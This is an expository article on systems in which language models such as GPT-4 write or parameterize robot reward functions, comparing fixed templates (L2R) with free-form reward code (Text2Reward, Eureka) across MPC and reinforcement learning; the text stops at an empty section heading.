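# Fixed reward templates and free-form reward code written by language models for robots

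## What does it mean for a language model to set a robot's reward?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state a robot can be in and each action it can take there. Separate software, called the optimizer, searches for the behavior with the highest total reward. Engineers have long written reward functions by hand. Since 2023, research groups have used large language models for part or all of that work. These are programs, such as GPT-4, that produce text and code from written requests. For example, a user asks for the robot to stand on its back legs, the model turns the request into a reward function, and the optimizer finds the leg movements.

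These systems differ in how much of the reward function the model writes. In some, engineers fix the terms of the reward and the model only supplies numbers for them. In others, the model writes the entire function as a program. Both kinds depend on a few ideas from robot control.

### Why a reward and not a motor command

A robot's motors accept low-level commands such as torques (the twisting force at a joint), and a controller has to supply new ones for every joint many times a second. People giving instructions describe the outcome they want instead. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts "robot standing up" with "applying 15 Nm to hip motor". The motor command covers only one instant at one of the four-legged robot's twelve joints, and whether 15 newton-meters is the right amount depends on the robot's weight, where its feet are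 and what the other eleven joints are doing.

Language models are poorly suited to working out motor commands, which differ from one robot to the next and hardly appear in the text the models learn from. Descriptions of how animals and people move are much more common in that text, and Yu and colleagues found that a model could describe complicated motions well in words. A reward is an intermediate step between such descriptions and motor commands. For example, "torso at this height, back level" is close enough to ordinary language for the model to write and exact enough for an optimizer to use.

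*A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) treats reward writing as one of several families of methods. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that output motor actions directly, after training on large amounts of robot data. In code-as-policy systems, a language model writes a control program out of existing skills such as walking or closing the hand, so what the robot can do depends on which skills people have already built. A reward needs no skill library, but it needs an optimizer and usually a simulator of the robot.

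### Rewards, costs and optimizers

Take the robot that should stand up. Let h be the height of its torso and ψ the height it ought to reach. A simple reward function is

R = −w · |h − ψ|

where w is a weight, zero or more, that determines how much this term counts against any others. The reward is highest, at zero, when the torso is exactly at the target. The quantity h − ψ is a residual term: it is zero when this part of the goal is met. Control engineers usually reverse the sign and work with w · |h − ψ|, a cost function, which the optimizer makes as small as possible. For a robot that is 10 centimeters too low, the reward is negative and the cost is positive by the same amount. Minimizing future cost is equivalent to maximizing future reward, as Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, point out, and the choice between them is mostly a matter of which field one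 comes from.

What the optimizer maximizes is the sum over time:

J = R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)

Here s is the state and a is the action at each step. A robot dog that crouches before a jump loses a little reward during the crouch but can regain it in the air, because the rewards are summed over the steps. Many hand-written rewards go wrong in this sum.

Model-predictive control (MPC), one of two kinds of optimizer discussed here, plans while the robot moves. The planner simulates a short stretch of the future and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. It sends the first action to the robot, measures where the robot ends up, and plans again. The length of the simulated stretch is called the planning horizon. A robot with a short horizon may push straight against a table leg because the benefit of going around it comes after the last step the planner simulates. Howell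 and colleagues describe this as a persistent weakness of MPC, though they add that planners often manage tasks much longer than their horizon. The advantage of MPC is that changing a weight in the cost function changes how the robot moves almost immediately.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy in advance. A policy is a function that takes in the state and returns an action. For a robot dog, it might read joint angles and body tilt and return twelve motor commands. Training works by trial and error, nearly always in simulation, and can take a million steps or far more. The finished policy needs no planner, but any change to the reward requires retraining before anyone can see its effect.

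Reinforcement learning struggles when reward is rare. Suppose a robot arm gets 1 for holding a cube at a marked height for two seconds and 0 for everything else. At first it will move about at random and get only zeros, which carry no information about what to try next. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds intermediate rewards, here for reaching toward the cube and for lifting it. The cube example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems in which language models write and revise rewards.

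With shaping, a robot can collect reward without doing what the designer wanted, so the designer needs a second measure, called the fitness function, to tell whether the reward worked. In the cube task, fitness is the share of attempts that end in a proper two-second hold. Eight successes in ten give a fitness of 0.8, however much reward the arm collected for reaching. The designer looks for the reward R that maximizes F(A(R)), where F is the fitness function and A(R) is the policy the robot learns from R alone.

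When R doesn't match what the designer wants, the result can be reward hacking, behavior that scores high on R but fails to achieve or harms the designer's goal. Google DeepMind (2020) describes an example from a Lego-stacking task. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

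Fitness functions can have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes tests of simulated care robots in which one policy scored well on the benchmark's own measure of scratching a patient's itch, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy had learned from a generated reward, but people wrote the benchmark's measure.

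### Writing rewards by hand

The case for using a language model starts with how badly people design rewards. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of RL researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal. The figures come from a survey of 24 practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), so the 92% represents 22 people.

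The 89% figure is less reliable. The survey asked whether people had seen suboptimal behavior after training, and it let them choose more than one answer. Of the 35 answers chosen, 31 (89%) were some form of yes. Only four of the roughly two dozen respondents answered no, so the share of people who answered yes is probably about 83%. That is still most of them, but the result describes a small group of people and their trained agents, not rewards in general.

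An experiment that Booth and colleagues ran alongside the survey gives a better reason to worry. They gave 30 people with RL experience, most of them graduate students, under an hour to train an agent in a tiny grid world. The goal was to keep the agent fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. More than half (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode this task.

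One participant's attempt shows how. The participant assigned 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. This ranking seems reasonable, but the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, since every step there gives 0.3 and walking to the food risks losing that reward. Most participants (83%) chose numbers this way, by judging how good each state was on its own. The optimizer acts solely on how rewards add up over time, but only about 30% of participants mentioned this.

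Rewards for larger problems have more numbers that can be set wrongly. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that rewards for humanoid walking have often had more than 20 terms, with separate terms for features such as posture, joint positions and foot placement. It also reports good walking with fewer than ten, so some of the terms may be there out of habit. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers asked the teams behind published self-driving systems how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight that described their process had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably.

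### Two ways to bring in a language model

The reward template is the more cautious design. Engineers write a fixed set of reward or cost terms in advance, such as one for torso height, and the language model can set only their target values and weights. If the template has no term for a robot's grip force, the model cannot add one, even if the user's request calls for it. This line of work began with Language to Rewards (L2R), a system that Yu and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. They say the restriction makes the system more stable but less flexible.

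In the other design, free-form reward code, the language model receives the task in words and a description of the robot and its surroundings in code, and it returns a reward function as a program. It chooses which quantities to measure, what formula to apply to each and how to combine them. *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and Eureka (Ma and colleagues) introduced the best-known systems of this type within months of L2R. The program can reward one thing until the gripper touches the cube and something else afterwards. It can also contain a mistake that no engineer foresaw, because no engineer fixed the terms.

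The two designs differ in whether engineers or the language model choose the reward terms. Both can involve generated code. The language model in L2R writes code too, but its lines only set parameters by calling functions that engineers wrote. In practice the difference can be small, because a model free to write any reward often writes something close to a template. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most generated reward programs are weighted sums, and that later rounds of revision mainly adjust the coefficients.

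### Reward form and optimizer are separate choices

L2R and Eureka, the two systems people most often compare, differ in both reward format and optimizer. L2R combines a template with MPC, while Eureka combines free-form code with RL. If L2R fails at a task, the template may lack the right term, or the planner's horizon may be too short. If a correction takes effect right away in L2R but only after another round of training in Eureka, the difference comes from the optimizer, not the reward format.

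Fixed templates and free-form code have each been used with both planners and reinforcement learning (RL). In *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026), a language model designs the whole cost function, including its terms, for a planner that controls a robot arm. Templates with RL appear mostly as baselines in papers about free-form code.

| | MPC (plans as the robot moves) | RL (trains a policy beforehand) |
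|---|---|---|
| **Reward template** | L2R, by Yu and colleagues | The "L2R" baselines of Ma and colleagues and Xie and colleagues |
| **Free-form reward code** | CoRAL, by Cicek and colleagues | Eureka, by Ma and colleagues; Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues |

Both papers label these baselines "L2R", but neither is the 2023 system. Xie and colleagues adapted the L2R prompt to RL, arguing that building the physics model a planner needs takes a lot of expert labor. Ma and colleagues made their own template, where possible from pieces of the reward functions that human experts had written for the same tasks. Both comparisons hold the optimizer fixed, so they come closer to isolating the form of the reward than a comparison of the original systems would. But the templates they test are not L2R's own, and the terms in a template limit how well it can work.

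The two choices also partly depend on each other. Some planners use derivatives to calculate how the cost would change if an action changed slightly, then adjust the action to lower the cost. They need smooth costs, and L2R's template has a mathematical form that suits them. A penalty that jumps from 0 to 1 when the hand loses contact with an object doesn't indicate to such a planner which small change would lower the cost. CoRAL's planner tries many random variations of a plan in simulation and favors the lower-cost ones, so it can use a penalty like that, and Cicek and colleagues include one in their example of a generated cost function.

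Even within RL, a reward that works with one algorithm may fail with another. In the food-and-water grid world, Booth and colleagues trained agents with the same reward function under two standard algorithms. Agents trained with one algorithm scored 232,055 on the true task over the whole of training, and those trained with the other scored 107. They also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, then changed one training setting and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Booth and colleagues did not test planners, and a grid world is very different from a robot, but the results are a reason to be wary of calling any reward function good without naming the optimizer that used it.

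## How does a fixed template turn a sentence into motion?

In Language to Rewards (L2R), Yu and colleagues pass a request through two calls to GPT-4 and then a planner. The first call expands the request into a description of the motion. The second turns that description into a few lines of code that set targets for reward terms. The planner, MuJoCo MPC, then searches for movements that score well on those terms. Engineers wrote everything else, including the reward terms and the functions that the model's code may call.

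### From a request to a few lines of code

In the first call, GPT-4 receives a form to complete. For the four-legged robot, the form is a list of sentences with blanks. One blank is for the height of the torso in meters, with a default of 0.3. Other blanks offer a choice, such as between facing a compass direction and turning at a certain speed. The prompt includes an instruction to leave out lines about single feet unless the task needs them.

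Twelve rules follow the form in the prompt. One supplies facts about this robot that a language model would not otherwise have: its torso is about 0.3 meters high when it stands on four feet and about 0.65 meters high when it stands upright on two. Another is that the model should assume the robot can do anything. The prompt contains no solved tasks, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training about how bodies move. When the instruction is to make the robot "stand upright on two back feet like a human", the model infers that the torso should point straight up and the front feet should leave the ground.

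The second call turns the completed form into code. Its prompt lists the functions the code may use. One sets targets for the torso, one sets positions for a foot, and one gives a foot a stepping rhythm. The prompt includes a sample answer with arbitrary numbers to show the format, but the sample does not solve any task. The prompt also tells the model not to invent functions and to guess when unsure of a value.

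For the standing task, GPT-4 called the torso function with a height of 0.65 meters, a pitch (upward tilt) of 90 degrees, no sideways roll, a location of (0, 0) and a heading of 0, which means east. It left the target velocity and turning speed empty. Four more lines of code put the front feet at 0.65 meters and the back feet on the ground.

The user never mentioned a location or a compass direction, but the code includes both because the function requires either a location or a velocity, and either a heading or a turning speed. A template limits what the model can specify, but it can also make the model specify things the user did not want.

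### The formula and its terms

The function calls fill in the parameters of this reward:

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

The sum runs over the terms of the template, numbered by i. For each term:

- rᵢ is the residual, such as h − ψ for torso height, calculated from the state s and the action a.
- ψᵢ is the parameter the model supplies, usually a target such as 0.65 meters.
- nᵢ is a norm, a function that turns the residual into a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere.
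- wᵢ is the weight.

The norm must be twice differentiable, meaning smooth enough for a planner to calculate its slope and curvature. The absolute difference |h − ψ| doesn't qualify because it has a corner at zero. Yu and colleagues square the residuals in their appendix, which removes the corner and makes large errors count for more. Missing the target by 20 centimeters counts four times as much as missing it by 10. The formula comes from MuJoCo MPC, where Howell and colleagues define costs as the same weighted sum.

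These are the terms for the four-legged robot:

| What the term compares with its target | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Torso location on the floor | 0.3 |
| Torso height | 1.0 |
| Heading | 0.3 |
| Pitch | 0.6 |
| Roll | 0.1 |
| Forward speed | 0.1 |
| Sideways speed | 0.1 |
| Turning speed | 0.1 |
| Foot position, forward and back (each foot) | 1 |
| Foot position, side to side (each foot) | 1 |
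| Foot height (each foot) | 2 |

With four feet, this makes 20 terms. A foot's target can also follow a rhythm, max(a · sin(2πbt + c), 0), where a is the size of the step, b is its frequency, c is its offset from the other feet, and t is the time, which the printed formula omits.

The second robot is a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand, and its template is shorter:

| What the term compares with its target | Default weight |
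|---|---|
| Distance between two objects, or the palm and an object | 5 |
| Object's location on the table | 5 |
| Object's height | 10 |
| Object's orientation | not printed |
| Opening of a drawer or faucet | 10 |

The prompt for this robot lists no function for an object's location on the table, so the model apparently cannot use that term. It can only specify that one object should be near another.

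It is less clear who sets the weights. In the main text, Yu and colleagues write that the language model adjusts both the parameters and the weights. In the appendix, they write that they chose the weights themselves to give the terms about the same magnitude, and that the model can change a term's parameters or switch the term off by setting its weight to zero. The printed prompts fit the appendix, since none of the listed functions takes a weight as an argument, but the foot functions let the model disable a term. The model therefore chooses the targets and decides which optional terms apply. It cannot add a term, change a norm or make pitch matter twice as much as height. It also cannot switch off torso height, pitch or roll, because the prompt requires a value for each.

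### A worked example

Suppose the robot stands on four feet with its torso level at 0.30 meters when the user asks it to stand upright. Two terms matter most for the torso:

- Height: the residual is 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35. Its square is 0.1225, and with a weight of 1.0 the cost is about 0.12.
- Pitch: the residual is 0 − 90 degrees, or −1.571 radians. Its square is 2.467, and with a weight of 0.6 the cost is about 1.48.

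The total is about 1.60, and pitch accounts for 92% of it even though it has the lower weight. One extra degree of tilt lowers the cost almost five times as much as one extra centimeter of height. The robot could remove most of the cost by sitting on its haunches with its back vertical, without getting any higher. The engineers chose weights to balance the terms, but the balance depends on the task and the units. If the code had left the angle in degrees, the pitch cost would have been 4,860.

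GPT-4's full answer also sets targets for the feet. Measured from the ground, each front foot starts 0.65 meters below its target, which adds 2 × 0.65², or about 0.85. Together the front feet add 1.69, slightly more than half of the new total of about 3.29. If the robot faces west, the unrequested heading term adds another 0.3 × π², or about 2.96, so turning the robot around would lower the total nearly as much as standing it up.

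### How MuJoCo MPC finds the movement

The planner has to discover how the robot can get up by simulating movements in MuJoCo, a physics engine, because the generated code doesn't describe any of the steps, such as shifting weight backward or pushing off with the front legs. Howell and colleagues report that MuJoCo can simulate a humanoid about 4,000 times faster than real time on a single processor thread, which leaves time to try many possible movements between one action and the next.

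While the robot carries out its current plan, the planner tries to improve that plan. It only needs to find a better plan, not the best one, because it runs again a moment later. Starting from the old plan saves a lot of computation because little has changed since the previous step.

L2R uses two methods for the improvement step. For walking with the four-legged robot, Yu and colleagues chose iLQG, a planner that relies on derivatives of the cost, because it produces smoother and more accurate movements. For handling objects with the arm and hand, they chose Predictive Sampling because it copes better with abrupt changes in cost. It tries random variations of the current plan and keeps the one with the lowest cost. Howell and colleagues included Predictive Sampling mainly as a simple teaching example and were surprised by how well it competed with established methods.

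### How well L2R worked in simulation

Yu and colleagues tested L2R on 17 tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for the arm and hand. (The conference version lists three more tasks for the four-legged robot, trotting, pacing and bounding, but its text still counts nine.) Some tasks tested whether the model understood an indirect request, such as turning toward the sunset. Others required difficult movements, such as standing on two feet or lifting two objects at once. For each task, they generated 10 responses from the language model and ran the controller 50 times on each, for a total of 500 runs.

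The L2R paper reports that L2R reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a code-as-policy baseline built on ready-made skills. L2R had a clearly higher success rate on 11 of the 17 tasks and did about as well as the alternatives on the rest.

The gap partly reflects the baseline's small set of skills. For the four-legged robot, these were turning to a heading, walking at a given speed and setting joint angles directly, so the model had to guess the joint angles for standing on two feet. The baseline did well on tasks close to its skills or to the examples in its prompt, such as touching an object or sitting down. It would presumably have scored higher with a skill for standing on two feet, but an engineer would have had to build that skill. The result is good evidence that a short list of reward terms covers more behaviors than a short list of skills, but weaker evidence about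 how L2R compares with a large skill library.

The 500 runs per task also help separate the language model's failures from the controller's. On most tasks, the controller succeeded almost every time once it had the right reward, so the failures came from the language model. Results varied more for standing on two feet and setting a banana upright, even with a good reward.

Yu and colleagues also tested L2R without its first step, with GPT-4 writing the code straight from the request. This version often failed on tasks that took more reasoning. For opening a drawer, its code tended to reward the drawer being open but not the hand reaching the handle. In one attempt at the standing task, it set the torso height to 0.6 meters and the pitch to zero, which describes a level body at twice its normal height.

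Yu and colleagues say the description step helps because it draws out what the model knows about motion. It may also help because its prompts contain knowledge supplied by the engineers. The form for the arm requires a line naming the object the palm should approach, so a model that fills it in is unlikely to leave out the handle. The upright height of 0.65 meters also appears only in the first prompt. Removing the first step therefore removes some of the engineers' knowledge as well as the model's chance to reason in words, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

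Performance also fell when the researchers deleted most of the rules from the prompts and kept only those about output format. It fell more when they cut the rules for writing code than when they cut those for describing the motion.

### Correcting the robot in conversation

Because the planner reacts immediately to a new reward, a user can watch the robot and correct it. Yu and colleagues demonstrate this with a moonwalk, which took four instructions:

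1. The user asks the robot to stand upright on its back feet, and GPT-4 writes the code described above.
2. The user says the front paws don't need to be at a certain height. GPT-4 drops the two front-foot targets, which removes the 1.69 from the starting cost in the worked example.
3. The user asks for a moonwalk. GPT-4 sets a velocity of −0.2 meters per second and has the back feet step in alternation, with a backward swing. This is just walking backward.
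4. The user explains that in a moonwalk the feet should swing as if moving forward, and asks for 0.5 meters per second. GPT-4 changes the velocity to −0.5 and reverses the sign of the swing, from −0.2 to 0.2.

The last correction changes three numbers, and anyone who knows the functions can see what each one does. The mistake in the third step was harmless and easy to spot because the robot moved right away and the user was watching.

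In a second dialogue, the user makes four separate requests to have the hand put an apple in a drawer: open the drawer, put the apple in, let go, and close the drawer. The user has to put the steps in order because L2R's rewards cannot change partway through a task. Yu and colleagues list this among the system's limitations, along with the need to write a new form by hand for each type of robot.

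### From simulation to real robots

To test the method on a real arm, Yu and colleagues used cameras to locate the objects and copied their positions into the simulator, where the planner worked out the movement. They also added a reward term, written by engineers, to keep the arm slow and steady. The arm picked up an apple in 7 of 10 attempts and a Rubik's cube in 7 of 10, and it opened a drawer in 8 of 10. With so few attempts, the true success rate for the apple could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. The tasks were also easier than many of the simulated ones. Yu and colleagues did not try the four-legged robot outside the simulator.

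Later work suggests that the planner, at least, can control a real robot. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) ran a planner closely related to iLQG on commercial robots. A four-legged robot walked on its hind legs and went into a handstand, and a full-sized humanoid walked. The planner updated its plan 50 times a second. The team had to adjust the simulator's default settings, because with them the simulated feet slipped and the planner produced jerky commands that could have been dangerous on a real robot.

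Zhang and colleagues' system divides the work as L2R does, but with a person in place of the language model. Engineers fixed the cost terms in advance, and a user changed targets and weights on screen while the robot moved. Neither group tested L2R's dialogue with a robot dog on walking hardware such as Zhang and colleagues used.

### Template systems since 2025

Much of the recent work on templates concerns robots that drive, where useful adjustments include speed, smoothness and distance from people. Several of these systems let the language model change the weights, which L2R's functions do not.

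Language models are unreliable at choosing weights, so *Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Zaragoza and TU Delft, asks GPT-4o-mini to rate the importance of each cost term from 0 to 10 instead. Software then divides each rating by the average of all the ratings to get the weights. In one test, the model was given a camera image of a narrow passage with people in it. It gave 8 to each of the two terms for staying on the path, 4 to keeping to the target speed, 7 to gentle acceleration and 6 to gentle turning. The average is 6.6, so the weights are about 1.21, 1.21, 0.61, 1.06 and 0.91.

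Dividing by the average keeps the weights on a stable scale, but a term then gains weight only if its rating rises by a larger factor than the average. This caused the only failures in the weight-setting test. When told to "be smoother", the model raised the ratings for smoothness in all ten attempts, but in two it raised the path ratings even more, so the final weights on smoothness did not go up. Each of the other five requests succeeded in all ten attempts. A change of weights took about three seconds from request to effect.

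In simulation, the robot averaged 1.41 meters per second when the user said it was in a hospital and 2.55 when the user said it was in a factory without people. It had no collisions in 60 runs, because Martinez-Baselga and colleagues keep collision avoidance as a hard constraint that the language model cannot edit. The robot followed requests less reliably when they only affected the cost function. When the user asked it to stay at least 1.5 meters from pedestrians, its closest approach averaged 1.16 meters. When told to drive carefully, it slowed down a lot but passed people at 0.15 meters, closer than its default of 0.22. The language model can also write a new cost term when the existing ones don't cover a request, so the system is not a pure template.

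The difference between a cost and a hard constraint also appeared in an experiment on a small heating device. In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues had a language model propose controller settings for an operator to approve. The operator phrased two requests the same way, asking for a temperature between 38 and 42 degrees and heater power between 20% and 70%. The power stayed in its range because that range was a hard constraint, but the temperature briefly went above 42 because its range was only a cost.

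*Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter template for a search-and-rescue robot with tracks and movable flippers. The language model may edit only 17 listed numbers, including cost weights, flipper settings and speed limits. Software clips each proposed value to a fixed range, limits how far it can move from the old value and then blends it with the old value. The robot stops while it waits for the new values.

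Two details weaken this protection. First, the cap and the blending factor are among the 17 numbers, so one edit could loosen the limit on the next. Second, the cap is the same for every number (0.18 by default). Unless the software rescales the numbers first, a single edit could change the weight on pitch (normally 15) by about 1%, but the target speed (normally 0.30 meters per second) by almost half.

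The adjusted controller did 42% better than one with fixed settings on a combined measure of tilt, swinging and impacts. Nearly all the gain came on stairs, and the fixed settings were slightly better on a single block. Gan and colleagues ran each test only three times, and they did not compare the language model with an expert who retuned the controller for each terrain. The results support changing the weights to suit the terrain more than using a language model to do it.

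Others have applied the idea to ordinary navigation software. In *LISN* (2025), a model that reads both images and text adjusts the parameters of a conventional planner so that a robot moves acceptably around people. The slow model runs in the background while a fast controller steers. In *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a language model fills in a structured form with destinations, areas to avoid and conditions such as times or events. Fixed checks accept or reject the form. Software then translates an accepted form into a costmap, a grid that rates how strongly the robot should avoid each patch of floor, and an unmodified route planner uses it.

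Chae and colleagues tested four language models on 150 written commands. Each model produced 107 to 142 correct forms that passed the checks, compared with 44 for a conventional parser. Each also produced 3 to 20 wrong forms that passed. In the driving experiments, the researchers gave the robots correct forms, so those tests do not show what happens when a wrong form passes the checks.

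## How do systems that write free-form reward code work?

The first reward program a language model writes is often poor, so Text2Reward and Eureka both revise it in cycles. In each cycle, the language model writes a reward, the system trains a policy on it in simulation, and the model rewrites the reward using feedback on what the robot learned. In Text2Reward, this feedback comes from a person who watches the trained robot. In Eureka, software measures the policy and writes the feedback, which makes it practical to try hundreds of rewards for a single task.

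Both groups ran their main experiments with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Their scores reflect what that model could do, and newer systems have surpassed them.

### What Text2Reward gives the language model

A reward program can only use quantities whose names the model has been given. Xie and colleagues therefore have an expert describe the simulator once, as a set of Python classes. Each class lists the properties and functions of one type of object. For a robot arm, these include the gripper's position, each joint's speed and a function that checks whether the gripper is holding something. Short comments give units and sizes. The user then adds a sentence such as "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters."

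The prompt also contains advice from engineers. They name helper functions for awkward calculations such as rotations. They list the usual parts of a reward for handling objects: the distance from gripper to object, the distance from object to goal, and a penalty for large movements. They also note that dividing a reward into stages can make training more stable. Much of this is the same kind of knowledge that engineers put into L2R's forms, but here the model can ignore it.

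Text2Reward can also include a worked example in the prompt. It searches a library of earlier tasks for the one whose instruction is closest in meaning to the new instruction, then adds that task's reward program. Xie and colleagues excluded the new task's own expert reward from the search so that GPT-4 could not copy it.

Before any training, software runs the new reward program. If the program crashes, the language model receives the error message and repairs the code. This step cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. It only catches code that cannot run, so it usually misses programs that reward the wrong behavior.

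### A reward in stages

GPT-4's programs for lifting a cube show what the worked example contributes. Without one, GPT-4 wrote little more than a weighted sum. It subtracted 0.4 times the distance to the cube and 0.4 times the error in height, and it added 0.2 for a successful grip. With an example in the prompt, it wrote stages:

- **Reaching:** 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in meters from gripper to cube. The function tanh climbs from 0 toward 1, so this term is about 0.24 at a distance of 20 centimeters and 1 at zero distance.
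- **Grasping:** 1 more while the gripper holds the cube.
- **Lifting:** 1 − tanh(5e), where e is the height still to go. This term applies only while the gripper holds the cube.
- **Success:** 5 in place of all the other terms, once the cube is high enough and the arm is nearly still.

The robot can earn a reward of at most 3 per step before it succeeds, so finishing the task always earns more than staying just short of completion. Xie and colleagues found that reward code with clear stages generally trained better policies than code that simply added up reward terms.

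An example can also mislead the model. For the task of turning on a faucet, the program based on an example rewarded turning the handle only while the gripper grasped it properly. The program written without an example rewarded any turning, so the robot could push the handle with one side of the gripper. Pushing was easier to learn, and this program did better.

### Revising the reward from a person's comments

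After training, a Text2Reward user sees a video of the robot and a graph of its progress, but none of the code. In one test, the arm had to place one cube on another and let go. It learned to stack the cube but never released it.

The values in the first reward may explain why. Holding the cube in the right place gave about 3 per step. Releasing it gave 5, but only after the cube had come to rest. While the grip was open and the cube was still moving, the reward fell to about 1. A robot learning by trial and error had to get through that drop before it could discover the reward of 5.

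The user commented that the robot should release the cube after stacking it, and GPT-4 added a penalty of 3 for holding on to a cube that was already in place. The new policy succeeded some of the time. In a second comment, the user asked for a denser reward, meaning one with more intermediate steps, and GPT-4 added terms for opening the gripper and moving toward the target.

Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first program had been written with a worked example. Programs written without an example improved less. These results come from three samples of each kind, and the researchers acted as the users. They used everyday language, but they knew how rewards work, and comments from someone who doesn't might help less.

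User feedback can also clarify an ambiguous request. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, the instruction did not specify which side of its body should face up. Under the first policy, the robot lay with the side up that the user did not want, and one sentence of feedback was enough to correct this.

### How well Text2Reward worked

Xie and colleagues compared generated rewards with expert ones on 17 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening drawers and pushing a chair. On 13 of them, policies trained on the generated reward roughly matched or beat those trained on the expert reward in learning speed and success rate. The researchers had tuned the RL settings for the expert rewards and then kept them fixed, which if anything favored the expert rewards.

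Some generated rewards beat the expert rewards because the robot had less to learn. For example, the expert reward for opening a cabinet door includes a final stage of holding the door steady, which GPT-4 left out.

The other six tasks were movements that had no expert reward or automatic measure of success, so the researchers watched videos of 100 attempts at each task and agreed on which had succeeded. A simulated one-legged robot learned to move forward (100% success), do a front flip (99%) and do a back flip (100%). A four-legged one learned to move forward (94%), lie down (98%) and wave a leg (95%). The researchers also transferred policies for picking up and stacking cubes to a real robot arm.

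Training a policy took from half an hour to ten hours, depending on the task. At that pace, a person can comment on only a handful of rewards.

### Eureka's search

Ma and colleagues took the person out of the cycle and ran it on a much faster simulator. One run of Eureka goes as follows:

1. A script copies the part of the simulator's source code that calculates what the robot observes. This code contains the names of the available variables, so nobody has to write a separate description.
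2. GPT-4 receives the code, a sentence about the task and some general advice on writing rewards. It writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
3. RL trains a policy on each program that runs.
4. The fitness function scores the policies, and the program behind the best one wins the round.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning program with a report on its training and writes 16 revised versions.

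Five rounds produce 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task, producing 400 candidates per task. A single search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

Eureka does not repair programs that crash. Instead, it generates 16 programs at a time, so at least one will probably run. If half of all programs crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 1 in 65,536. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

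### One reward and three edits

To show what GPT-4 changes between rounds, Ma and colleagues print a reward for a simulated five-fingered hand that has to turn a cube to a target orientation. The first version adds two terms. One depends on r, a measure of how far the cube's orientation is from the target, which is zero when they match. The other depends on d, the distance from the cube to the nearest fingertip. The printed example contains three kinds of edit:

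| Kind of edit | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| A number | exp(−20r) | exp(−30r) |
| A functional form | d | exp(−10d), kept between 0 and 1 |
| A new term | nothing about spin | subtract a penalty when the cube spins faster than 0.5 |

The later version also gives the three terms weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Changing 20 to 30 makes the orientation term stricter. Before weighting, a cube that is 30 degrees off gets 0.60 instead of 0.71, so correcting the remaining error adds more reward. The drawback is that a cube 90 degrees off gets about 0.01 instead of 0.05, so the term gives even less guidance when the error is large.

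The second edit corrects a mistake. The earlier program added the distance d itself, so the reward went up as the fingers moved away from the cube. The new formula gives 1 at zero distance and about 0.37 at 10 centimeters.

The new term contains a mistake of its own. It is named "angular velocity penalty" in the code, but its value, exp(−5 · (speed − 0.5)), shrinks as the cube spins faster. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold of 0.5, 0.08 at a speed of 1, and less than 0.001 at a speed of 2, so a hand that spins the cube very fast is barely penalized.

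GPT-4 made the same mistake in another example from the paper, with a threshold of 5. The revised reward still did better than the one before it, scoring 10.43 successes in a row against 9.29. Each score comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be luck. Eureka selects only on the fitness score, so a program can win a round even if one of its terms does the opposite of what its name suggests.

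### Reward reflection

A fitness score shows how well a policy did but not which term of the reward was responsible. Ma and colleagues therefore require each program to output its individual terms as well as their total. During training, software records each term's value and the fitness score at about ten points and compiles them into a text report called reward reflection.

The report comes with rules for reading the numbers. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes during training, the policy is not learning from it, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should shrink it.

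For example, the two terms in one reward for a running humanoid were exp(v), where v is forward speed, and exp(h), where h is torso height. In the training report, the speed term grew from about 1 to 204 while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 identified the height term as having little effect, changed the formulas to exp(v/5) and exp(h/10), and added a penalty for effort.

Before the edit, at the speeds the humanoid had reached, an extra meter per second added roughly 60 times as much reward as an extra meter of height. The edit reduced that ratio to about 5. The humanoid's score, which measures how fast it runs, rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

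Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka with a shorter report that contained only the fitness scores. The average score fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The drop was larger for robots with many joints, whose rewards have to combine more quantities.

### How well Eureka worked

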